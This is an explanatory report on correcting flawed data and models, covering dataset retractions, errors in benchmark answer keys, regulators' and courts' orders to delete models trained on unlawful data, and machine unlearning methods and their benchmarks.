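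By March 2026, Springer Nature had completed most of its 38 retractions and IEEE had issued expressions of concern on 25 articles, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Several papers from other publishers were still available without a retraction.

*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a proposal to catch such data earlier. Medical experts would collect the data, an outside service would validate it, and journals would ask authors for a certificate before considering a paper. Felix Ritchie, who developed a widely used framework for data access, wants a public register of validated datasets. These measures would have stopped the autism papers, but they would cost money, and a small but genuine dataset on a rare disease might never get a certificate.

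### Why retracting a dataset is harder than retracting a paper

A journal's editor decides whether to retract a paper, using guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). A retracted paper normally stays online, clearly marked as retracted, with the reasons attached. Databases such as Retraction Watch's then relay the retraction to libraries and reference software.

Datasets have no equivalent system. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) describes guidance from COPE and FORCE11, a scholarly communication group. The right response depends on the fault, whether the depositor replies, what the repository can restrict, and whether the data belongs to a paper. A journal, a repository and a researcher may all have a say, but only the repository can change the dataset's page.

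Under the guidance, the response depends on the type of fault. For a dispute over authorship, the parties should agree on a correction to the record. If a legal problem or a risk to people can't be resolved, the repository should remove the data and leave a *tombstone page*, which records that the dataset existed but not why it was removed. Under the deprecation framework by Luccioni and colleagues, by contrast, creators should publish their reasons. If the data is scientifically unsound, the repository should issue a retraction notice, and Curty suggests keeping the files available so that others can examine them.

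Curty searched for retracted datasets and found 40 records, of which only 13 contained actual data. All 13 had a retraction note, but some notes gave detailed reasons and others just a sentence. Twelve had some form of the word "retracted" in the title, which also puts the warning into the suggested citation. Only one repository, OpenICPSR, blocked further downloads. Among the five records with usable dates, the time from publication to retraction ranged from less than a day to 1,871 days (just over five years).

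Later users may still miss the notice. The Retraction Watch database does not index datasets, so researchers can't look them up there as they would papers. The repositories in the sample kept each dataset's original DOI and usually added a new version, so someone who follows an old citation has a reasonable chance of seeing the warning, but someone who already has the files does not. In one record, "RETRACTED" was added to every file name, which partly addresses this problem because any later copy includes the warning.

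Other researchers had hardly used the 13 datasets, each of which had at most two citations, mostly from the paper it belonged to. The stroke and diabetes data was used in 125 studies, but the website hosting it treats it as acceptable. Retraction procedures have developed mainly at research archives, where datasets often belong to a single paper, but some of the most reused data is hosted elsewhere.

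Kaggle could adopt the archives' method without deciding whether the stroke data is real. It could keep the data online and add a warning to the title that nobody has verified the patients. New users would see the warning, and auditors could still examine the evidence. Gibson and colleagues want the data removed, which would do more to stop careless users, who might ignore a warning. But if an unexplained error page replaced the data, people who already have copies wouldn't learn about the problem from it.

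### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Errors in a benchmark distort the scores of the models it tests. For example, if the official answers to 10 of a test's 100 questions are wrong, a model that answers those 10 correctly loses marks for them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 90 sound questions | 80 | 78 |
| Correct answers to the 10 faulty questions | 10 | 3 |
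| Answers that match the wrong key | 0 | 5 |
| Published score | 80 | 83 |
| True score | 90 | 81 |

Model A answers more of the valid questions correctly but ranks lower. It loses a point for each correct answer to a question with a wrong key, while Model B gains five points by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Model B might have picked up a common misconception shared by the people who wrote the key, or its training data might have included the answers. A model that gave the true answer to every question would score at most 90.

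Faulty benchmark questions matter most when models score near the top of the scale. If two models scored 30 and 50, ten bad questions would be unlikely to change their order. Near the top, many of the questions that models still get wrong may be faulty.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured label errors in ten popular test sets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that looked wrong and paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, an image collection. If a somewhat higher share of the ImageNet pictures had been mislabelled, a smaller model would have outperformed a larger one on the corrected labels.

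### Two corrected benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Its creators accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer. This kept out easy questions but let in some whose official answer was wrong, because a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 3,000 to 2,500 questions by April 2025, after its creators invited the public to report bad ones. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The creators' own review of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures come from different samples and methods, and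 neither is a simple count of mistakes, because specialists can reasonably disagree about some research questions.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision by other researchers, confirmed or repaired 1,811 of the 2,500 questions and set the other 689 aside as uncertain. The models they tested scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revision than on the original. A reader who compared an old score on the original with a new one on the revision could mistake the increase for progress.

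SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark SWE-bench, was abandoned a year and a half after its release. SWE-bench gives a model a real fault in a piece of software and grades the repair with automated tests. Some of the tests were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33% on the new set, although the model had not changed.

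In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct repairs. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The proportion is probably lower among the other tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate.

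OpenAI also found that leading models, including its competitors', could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail, so a rising score may partly reflect what was in the training data. Better tests would not have solved the memorization problem, since the tasks and their solutions had been public for years.

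### How each remedy affects comparisons

A benchmark's maintainers can choose between several remedies, or combine them.

| Remedy | What the maintainer does | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | Changes the questions or answers without saying so | Scores from two different tests appear under one name, and readers can't separate them |
| Published errata | Lists the known errors but leaves the files alone | Old and new scores stay comparable, errors included; anyone with the individual answers can leave out the bad questions |
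| Numbered new version | Releases the corrected test under a new number or name | Scores are comparable within a version but not between versions |
| Rescoring | Marks old answers again with the corrected key | Old and new models are comparable on the better test, if their answers survive |
| Retirement of the test | Stops using it or recommends that others stop | Old scores stay comparable with one another, but not with scores on a replacement |

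A silent fix is the worst choice, even when every change is an improvement. In the example above, correcting the key would raise Model A's score from 80 to 90. If its developer tested it again and nobody knew about the correction, the model would appear to have improved by ten points.

Rescoring gives the most useful comparison, but it depends on records that many developers don't publish. Developers who kept every answer can apply a new key with little work, but those who kept only the total have to run the model again, and a hosted model may have been retired by then. Even saved answers don't help if the correction changes the wording of a question, because they were given in response to the old wording.

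In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation images, allowed more than one correct label when an image contained several objects, and rescored existing models. The newest models' gains over older ones were substantially smaller than on the original labels, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning quirks in how the images were first labeled.

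## Must a model be withdrawn when its training data was unlawful?

Data can be accurate and well documented but still unlawful to use, for example because a company collected it without people's consent or copied songs that belong to someone else. The remedy used to be, usually, a fine and an order to delete the data. Since 2019, US regulators have sometimes also told companies to destroy the models they trained on it. Neither US nor European law requires this in every case, so the outcome depends on how a regulator or court weighs the violation against the value of the model.

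### What remains after the data is gone

Deleting unlawful data does not change a model already trained on it. A company that has to delete photographs can't train anything else on them, but it can keep earning money from the face recognition model it trained on them and even use that model to help build the next one.

Deleting the training data may not protect people from a model already trained on it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes two harms that can continue. A model can repeat its training data, as when Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT. It can also use what it has learned to guess the health or religion of people whose records were never in the data.

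Rohit Chopra, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to this gap in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. He dissented partly because the fine did not take back the value that the data had added to YouTube's prediction algorithm. When the FTC later ordered another company to delete its models, he called the decision "an important course correction" in a statement that Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote. He wrote that earlier votes had let lawbreakers keep technology that owed much of its value to "ill-gotten data".

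### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has used model deletion orders to enforce both a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and a law on children's privacy online. The table lists the best-known cases, including one in which the FTC chose a milder remedy.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It harvested Facebook users' personal data while claiming to collect nothing that identified them, and used it to target advertising | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it "in whole or in part" |
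| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | The retained data, and any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with it |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app, 2022 | It collected children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Models and algorithms, in nearly the same words as for Everalbum |
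| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | It used children's voice recordings to train speech recognition and misled parents about deleting them | No existing model; Amazon could not use deleted recordings to build or improve models in future |
| Ring, Amazon's camera company, 2023 | It mishandled customers' video recordings | The recordings, and models developed from reviewing and labelling them, unless this was technically infeasible |
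| Rite Aid, complaint in 2023 and order in February 2024 | Its biased face recognition system wrongly identified customers as criminals | Customers' photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |

Wilf-Townsend points out that the Alexa case restricted only future training, although it often appears in lists of model deletion orders. Amazon kept its existing speech models. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the Ring order of the same year, especially as the FTC accused Amazon of repeatedly finding, over several years, that it was failing to honour customers' deletion requests.

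The main complaint against Rite Aid was about how its system treated people in its shops, whereas the earlier complaints were about how companies had obtained or kept data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an article by the legal scholar Christina Lee, describes how regulators and litigants have extended the remedy beyond unlawfully collected data.

Little is public about whether the companies complied. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy the year before the FTC's order, so no working business was left to monitor. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models, according to Mintz (2024). An outsider can't readily confirm that a company has erased every copy of a file from its computers and backups, so the FTC probably relies heavily on what companies certify.

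The FTC's legal basis for ordering a model's destruction is also largely untested. The agency settles most of its privacy cases, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on when it may issue such an order. He traces the power to the general rules on injunctions, under which a court weighs the interests of both sides and of the public.

### A possible retreat in 2026

The FTC was still using the remedy in January 2025, when it included similar terms in its orders against two data companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. A few days later it settled with the video game maker Cognosphere without asking it to delete any model, although it had accused that company too of collecting data unlawfully.

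Its next important case concerned photos from the dating site OkCupid. In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, OkCupid did not tell its users, sign a formal agreement or restrict how Clarifai could use the photos.

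The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the settlement prohibits the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and share personal data. The settlement imposed no fine. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai, which had the models, of wrongdoing, so Clarifai was under no order to destroy them.

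On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos anyway, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. This is one of the few cases with any public confirmation that such models are gone, and the confirmation came from the company itself, 12 years after it received the photos. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether customers or other developers still have versions of them.

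On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took this as a sign that the FTC might abandon such orders. One speech and one settlement aren't a formal change of policy, but they suggest that companies have less reason to expect a deletion order than in 2024.

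### The argument that deletion goes too far

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, supports model deletion in some cases but thinks the FTC's version is badly designed.

1. The FTC's usual wording covers any model that a company trained even partly on unlawful data. There is no minimum amount, so he calls this a "no bad bytes" rule.
2. FTC officials justify the rule as *disgorgement*, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained.
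3. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that resulted from the wrong. The claimant has to provide a reasonable estimate of that profit.
4. Large models learn from so much data that a single source may contribute almost nothing to their value. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of its data.
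5. Destroying a model like that over one unlawful source would cost the developer far more than it gained from the wrong. The rule also takes no account of how much harm the developer did or whether it knew that the data was unlawful.
6. The risk of such a loss could discourage people from building useful models. It would also let anyone with a small but valid claim demand a huge settlement, because the developer could not afford to lose in court.

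He concludes that courts should first estimate how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, courts should consider how culpable the developer was, how ordering or refusing deletion would affect each side and the public, and whether a milder order would be enough.

He compares the second situation to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the overlap is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the mistake, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay. A developer who bought a dataset in good faith could be in a similar position, but not one who ignored repeated warnings.

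Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's cases may have been proportionate. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools largely from the disputed data, though the FTC's complaints contain little detail about how the companies trained them. He objects mainly to what would happen if private litigants applied the same rule to a leading language model.

### A small share of an expensive model

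The fourth step needs some care because a source's share of the data can differ greatly from its share of the value. Suppose a developer trains a general language model on ten trillion tokens, of which ten billion, or 0.1%, are unlawful. Replacing the model would cost $100 million. The first two rows of the table are based on different assumptions about what the unlawful data added, and the third describes a small, specialised model. All the figures are invented.

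| Model and unlawful data | Cost of deletion | Value added by the unlawful data | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model; ordinary web text, worth as much per token as the rest | $100 million | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| General model; medical records that make it useful to hospitals | $100 million | $20 million | 5 |
| Face recognition model; most of its training photographs | $2 million | $1.6 million | 1.25 |

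In the first case, deletion looks excessive even as a deterrent. If regulators caught only one offender in ten, a fine of $1 million would cancel out the expected gain of $100,000. Deletion would cost a hundred times that fine, a penalty needed only if regulators caught one offender in a thousand. In the third case, deletion costs little more than the company gained, and even a modest chance of escaping detection would justify the difference.

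The calculation also changes if many people have the same complaint. One publisher that supplied 0.1% of the training data has a weak case for destroying the whole model, but 500 such publishers together supplied half the data and have a stronger one. Wilf-Townsend recommends hearing such claims together, since a court that takes them one at a time could dismiss each as trivial.

Even a small share of unlawful data can cause serious continuing harm. If the ten billion tokens include patients' records that users can extract, those patients are at risk for as long as the model stays online. Wilf-Townsend would allow a court to order deletion in that situation if nothing else could prevent the harm, even at a disproportionate cost to the developer.

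### Deterrence and the narrower remedies

The argument for a strict rule is that fines are hard to set. Regulators struggle to price a loss of privacy and to work out how much a large company earned from one set of data. Deletion avoids both calculations. Rebecca Slaughter, another former FTC commissioner, wanted companies to learn from the remedy that collecting data illegally to train models was "not worth it". Deletion also helps private claimants, because US courts often refuse to award damages for a loss of privacy that they can't value in money.

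Deletion also stops further use of the model. A company that has paid a fine may reasonably keep using a profitable model, and nothing discourages this if the fine covers only the original collection of the data.

A court could reduce the harm without withdrawing the model. It could order the developer to filter certain answers, fine-tune the model to avoid them, or try to remove the data's influence from the weights. It could also impose a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays a rights holder each time the model produces something too close to a protected work. This would give the developer a financial reason to prevent such outputs without requiring the court to choose the technical method.

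All of these are harder to supervise than deletion. Filters and fine-tuning are only partly effective, and a licence needs a rule for when output is too close to the original. The developer should perhaps pay if 90% of a passage matches, but a judge would still have to decide whether 80% is enough and whether it matters which words differ. Wilf-Townsend admits that courts may sometimes prefer deletion simply because it is easier to administer.

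Even a deletion order would not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, because court orders normally bind only the parties to a case. Wilf-Townsend is unsure whether this should count for or against ordering deletion. The order might do the victim little good, but a developer should not escape a penalty because it spread the harm more widely.

### Personal data in a European model

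Under European privacy law, the first question is whether the model still contains personal data. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The EDPB considers a model anonymous if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract their personal data from the model itself, and very unlikely that the model would reveal it in answer to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it. The fact that a model's weights are only numbers does not by itself make the model anonymous. Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and a developer can't simply assert that its model passes.

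Whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on who has access to it. A model that only a company's employees can use faces fewer kinds of attack than one available to an unknown number of people. Developers of open-weight models will therefore probably find anonymity harder to prove, since anyone can examine the weights using any method. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can't be anonymous, because it is meant to reproduce that person's data.

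The EDPB then considers what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully.

- *The same company uses a model that still contains personal data.* Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful too. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's grounds for using data without consent, the earlier breach counts in the assessment.
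- *Another company uses a model that still contains personal data.* That company should make appropriate checks first, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the checks should be.
- *The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone puts it into use.* If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users enter.

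Under the European approach, a developer could break the law in training, make the model anonymous and keep the commercial benefit. The FTC's orders were meant to prevent this. European regulators can still punish the original breach, and the EDPB confirms that their powers include ordering the erasure of a model.

Regulators are supposed to use that power sparingly. A regulator can impose a fine, temporarily limit the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as this is proportionate. It can consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the risk to the people concerned, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. This is close to the test that Wilf-Townsend wants US courts to adopt.

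### Do the weights contain a copy?

Under copyright law, whether a court can order a model destroyed or recalled depends largely on whether its weights contain a copy of the works it was trained on. British courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. German law gives rights holders a similar claim and also lets them demand the recall of unlawful copies, unless this would be disproportionate. If the weights contain a copy of a song, a court could in principle treat the model file like a pirated disc. If they don't, only the copying during training or the model's output can infringe. A court can ban those acts or award damages, but the model itself is not an infringing copy that it can order destroyed.

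In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers a week apart. The London case was about Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose version 1.5 stayed in circulation after Runway withdrew it. Getty Images accused Stability AI, Stable Diffusion's developer, of training it on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because the evidence indicated that it took place outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*.

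Getty was left with a claim of *secondary infringement*, which covers importing or distributing infringing copies. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Getty had to show that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article need not be a physical object. But she rejected the claim because the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are only the product of patterns that the model learned in training.

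The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI agreed that it had used the lyrics for training but argued that its models stored only statistical patterns. The court found that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly in response to simple requests, such as asking for the words of a named song. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared these answers with the originals and decided that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

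The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that this held even though the text existed only as numerical probabilities, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the weights it was. The court also rejected OpenAI's defence based on the EU's exception for text and data mining.

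GEMA won an injunction against OpenAI, disclosure of information and a right to damages, with the amount to be set later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court did not order the destruction of GPT-4, but its reasoning makes destruction easier to request. In the court's view, the weights would still contain a copy of the lyrics even if a filter stopped ChatGPT from displaying them.

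The two judgments conflict less directly than they appear to. The Munich court had examples of a language model reproducing lyrics, whereas the London judge no longer had to rule on whether Stable Diffusion's images copied Getty's. A model may memorise a few famous songs and retain no recognisable version of most other works. If so, whether weights contain a copy has to be decided separately for each work and each model. It would then be hard to rule against a whole model on the evidence of nine songs.

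### The appeals and what they could change

Neither judgment settled the matter. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had appealed, arguing that the Munich court had misunderstood how its models work. The EU's highest court was also due to consider related questions in a Hungarian case, C-250/25, which the Munich court had pointed to.

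On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six musical works. GEMA had given Suno's model the lyrics, title and style of each song but no instructions about the melody. The court found infringement in the training, in the copy inside the model and in the music it produced, according to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*. The finding covered even training that took place in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that the text and data mining exception failed again. The ruling extends the reasoning from words to music, but the same chamber issued both decisions, so the second is not independent support for the first.

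In London, Smith herself gave Getty permission to appeal. She said that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model (transcript, The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

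The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings the weights into the UK only when people download them. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful even if Getty ultimately won. The ruling would then apply to downloaded copies, which are the hardest to recall, but not to the web version, which Stability could switch off at once.

The US Copyright Act also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" such copies can be made. A model that reproduces a protected text might count as such an article even if its weights are not themselves a copy. The New York Times relies on this clause in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which asks for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. The clause doesn't require destruction, and judges would again have to weigh the hardship to each side.

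### The Anthropic book settlement

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, the largest payment in this field. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, did not affect the company's models. According to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026), the judge had found that the company stored more than seven million pirated books.

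Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of them, except where the law required it to keep them as evidence. It did not have to destroy or retrain a model. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. The remaining claim was about obtaining and keeping pirated copies, so the remedy applied to those copies.

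The $1.5 billion payment was nevertheless large compared with the cost of training a model. Wilf-Townsend cites a report that Anthropic spent "a few tens of millions of dollars" training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its leading models in early 2025. For a developer with similar costs, a payment of that size could be a stronger deterrent than having to retrain a model, even though any benefit from the pirated books stays in the weights.

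## Can a model be made to forget instead of being retrained?

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, had already trained a model on UK Biobank's health records when the charity emailed to tell him that some volunteers had withdrawn, as they may at any time, and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) describes the request as reasonable but nearly impossible to fulfil. Deleting the records from his files would not change the model, so he would have to retrain it without their data, and do so again whenever another volunteer withdrew.

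Machine unlearning aims to get the same result as retraining with less computation. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this for k-means clustering, a simple kind of model that sorts records into groups around central points. Each centre is an average, so deleting one record from a large group barely moves it. One of the paper's algorithms rounds the centres to a grid and retrains only if the deletion would have changed a rounded centre. The two algorithms handled a series of deletions over 100 times faster, on average, than a standard method.

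Deep learning has no such shortcut, because each change to the weights builds on all the earlier ones. A single record therefore indirectly affects everything the model learns afterwards.

### What counts as forgetting

Training involves chance. A developer who trains twice on the same data gets two slightly different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare the ranges of models that two procedures could produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual one, which needs a few symbols:

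- *D* is the full training dataset.
- *F* is the *forget set*, the part of *D* whose influence the developer wants to remove.
- *R* is the *retain set*, everything in *D* except *F*.
- Train(*R*) is a model trained from scratch on *R*.
- Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) is the original model after the unlearning procedure.

*Exact unlearning* means that Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) and Train(*R*) have the same probability distribution. Each possible model is as likely to come from unlearning as from retraining, so nobody could tell from the weights which one the developer used.

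*Approximate unlearning* only requires the two distributions to be close:

Dist(Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*), Train(*R*)) ≤ τ

Here Dist measures the difference between two distributions, and τ (tau) is the largest difference allowed. Dist can compare the models' weights or their answers. A claim of approximate unlearning means little unless the developer states both the measure and the limit.

One popular version uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any set *S* of possible models, it requires that

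Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *S*] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. If retraining would produce a certain kind of model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce it between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. A δ above zero allows a little extra difference.

This version comes from *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect a model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained this way already meets the approximate definition for a single deletion, without any change. The guarantee weakens as deletions add up, and in the simplest case ε becomes *k* times as large for *k* records. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) rejects differential privacy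 as a substitute for deletion because each record keeps some influence, without which the model could not learn.

Neither definition requires the model to fail on the deleted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a *memorisation score*, which is the chance that a model gives an example's recorded label after training with that example, minus the chance after training without it. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model will probably call it a chair only if that photograph was in its training data, so the score is close to 1 and unlearning should change the answer. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the score is close to 0 because the model would recognise it from all the other cats, and correct unlearning barely changes the model.

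### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way of training that makes exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated".

1. The developer randomly splits the data into *shards*, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice.
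4. When a user asks a question, all the models answer and the developer combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model, starting from the weights saved before the record's slice came in.

The other models were not trained on the record, so they need no change. The result is exact because the developer has retrained everything the record affected.

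Ignoring slices, one deletion from a dataset with 20 equal shards means retraining one shard, or 5% of the data. If the developer collects 20 random deletions and handles them together, several will probably fall in the same shard. A given shard has a 95% chance of being unaffected by any one deletion, and a 0.95^20 chance, about 36%, of being unaffected by all 20. On average, the developer has to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8 shards, or 64% of the data.

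| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling the 20 requests one at a time would take 20 retrainings of 5% each, as much work as retraining the whole model once. Waiting for a batch saves computation, but the people who asked first have to wait longest. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards (the last row of the table). Slicing helps less, saving at most a third of the work on average for one random deletion, and the developer has to store all the saved weights.

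Small models also tend to be less accurate, because each learns from less data. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster. The share of images whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each shard had too few pictures of each category.

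The researchers reduced this loss by starting every shard's model from one already trained on other images. In one test of this method, with ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But deleting an image from the starting model's training data would still require retraining that model and everything built on it.

SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on what the model has revealed. But someone might ask for deletion because a published model exposed something about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to such requests by selecting each shard independently of the others.

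Developers have to choose SISA before training, which is the main obstacle to using it for today's language models. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers cannot add SISA to an already trained model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and that such methods are very expensive at that scale. Researchers are still looking for alternatives, and *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion for language models with billions of weights. The German search company Xayn avoided the problem by training a small separate model for each user on top of a shared one. According to Pastis, Xayn can delete one user's model without affecting anyone else's.

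### Changing a finished language model

A developer that has already trained its model in the ordinary way has to rely on approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights. These methods fall into three main families.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. Training normally changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent changes them to increase the loss on the forget set. The same weights also support the model's other abilities, so pushing too far damages those as well. Developers therefore usually add a second goal, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, describe:

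total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The model is trained to make the total as small as possible. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted text, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at the text it should keep. The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to protecting the rest of the model.

*Preference-style objectives* adapt a technique for teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer and penalises the model for still assigning it a high probability. NPO and gradient ascent are both limited because they target particular wordings. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research in which models stopped producing the target text but gave the same information in other words.

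Some methods alter a model's *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. The best known, RMU, trains the model to produce lists close to random values when it gets questions on an unwanted topic. This leaves the later stages of the model with little information for a useful answer.

A filter blocks a model's answer without changing its weights. When people download an open-weight model, the file includes any changes to the weights but not the filter.

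Not every change to the weights counts as removal. Yoon and colleagues would call most of these methods suppression or obfuscation, and reserve "machine unlearning" for cases where the developer can show that the result resembles a model retrained without the data.

### How researchers test for forgetting

Three benchmarks dominate the field, and they measure different things. The table draws on descriptions by Yoon and colleagues and by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues in *OpenUnlearning* (2025).

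| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What counts as success | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | It rates right and wrong answers much as a retrained model does | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Six criteria, including not repeating the text, not knowing its contents and not revealing that it was in the training data | For the privacy test; the memorisation tests simply reward low scores |
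| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

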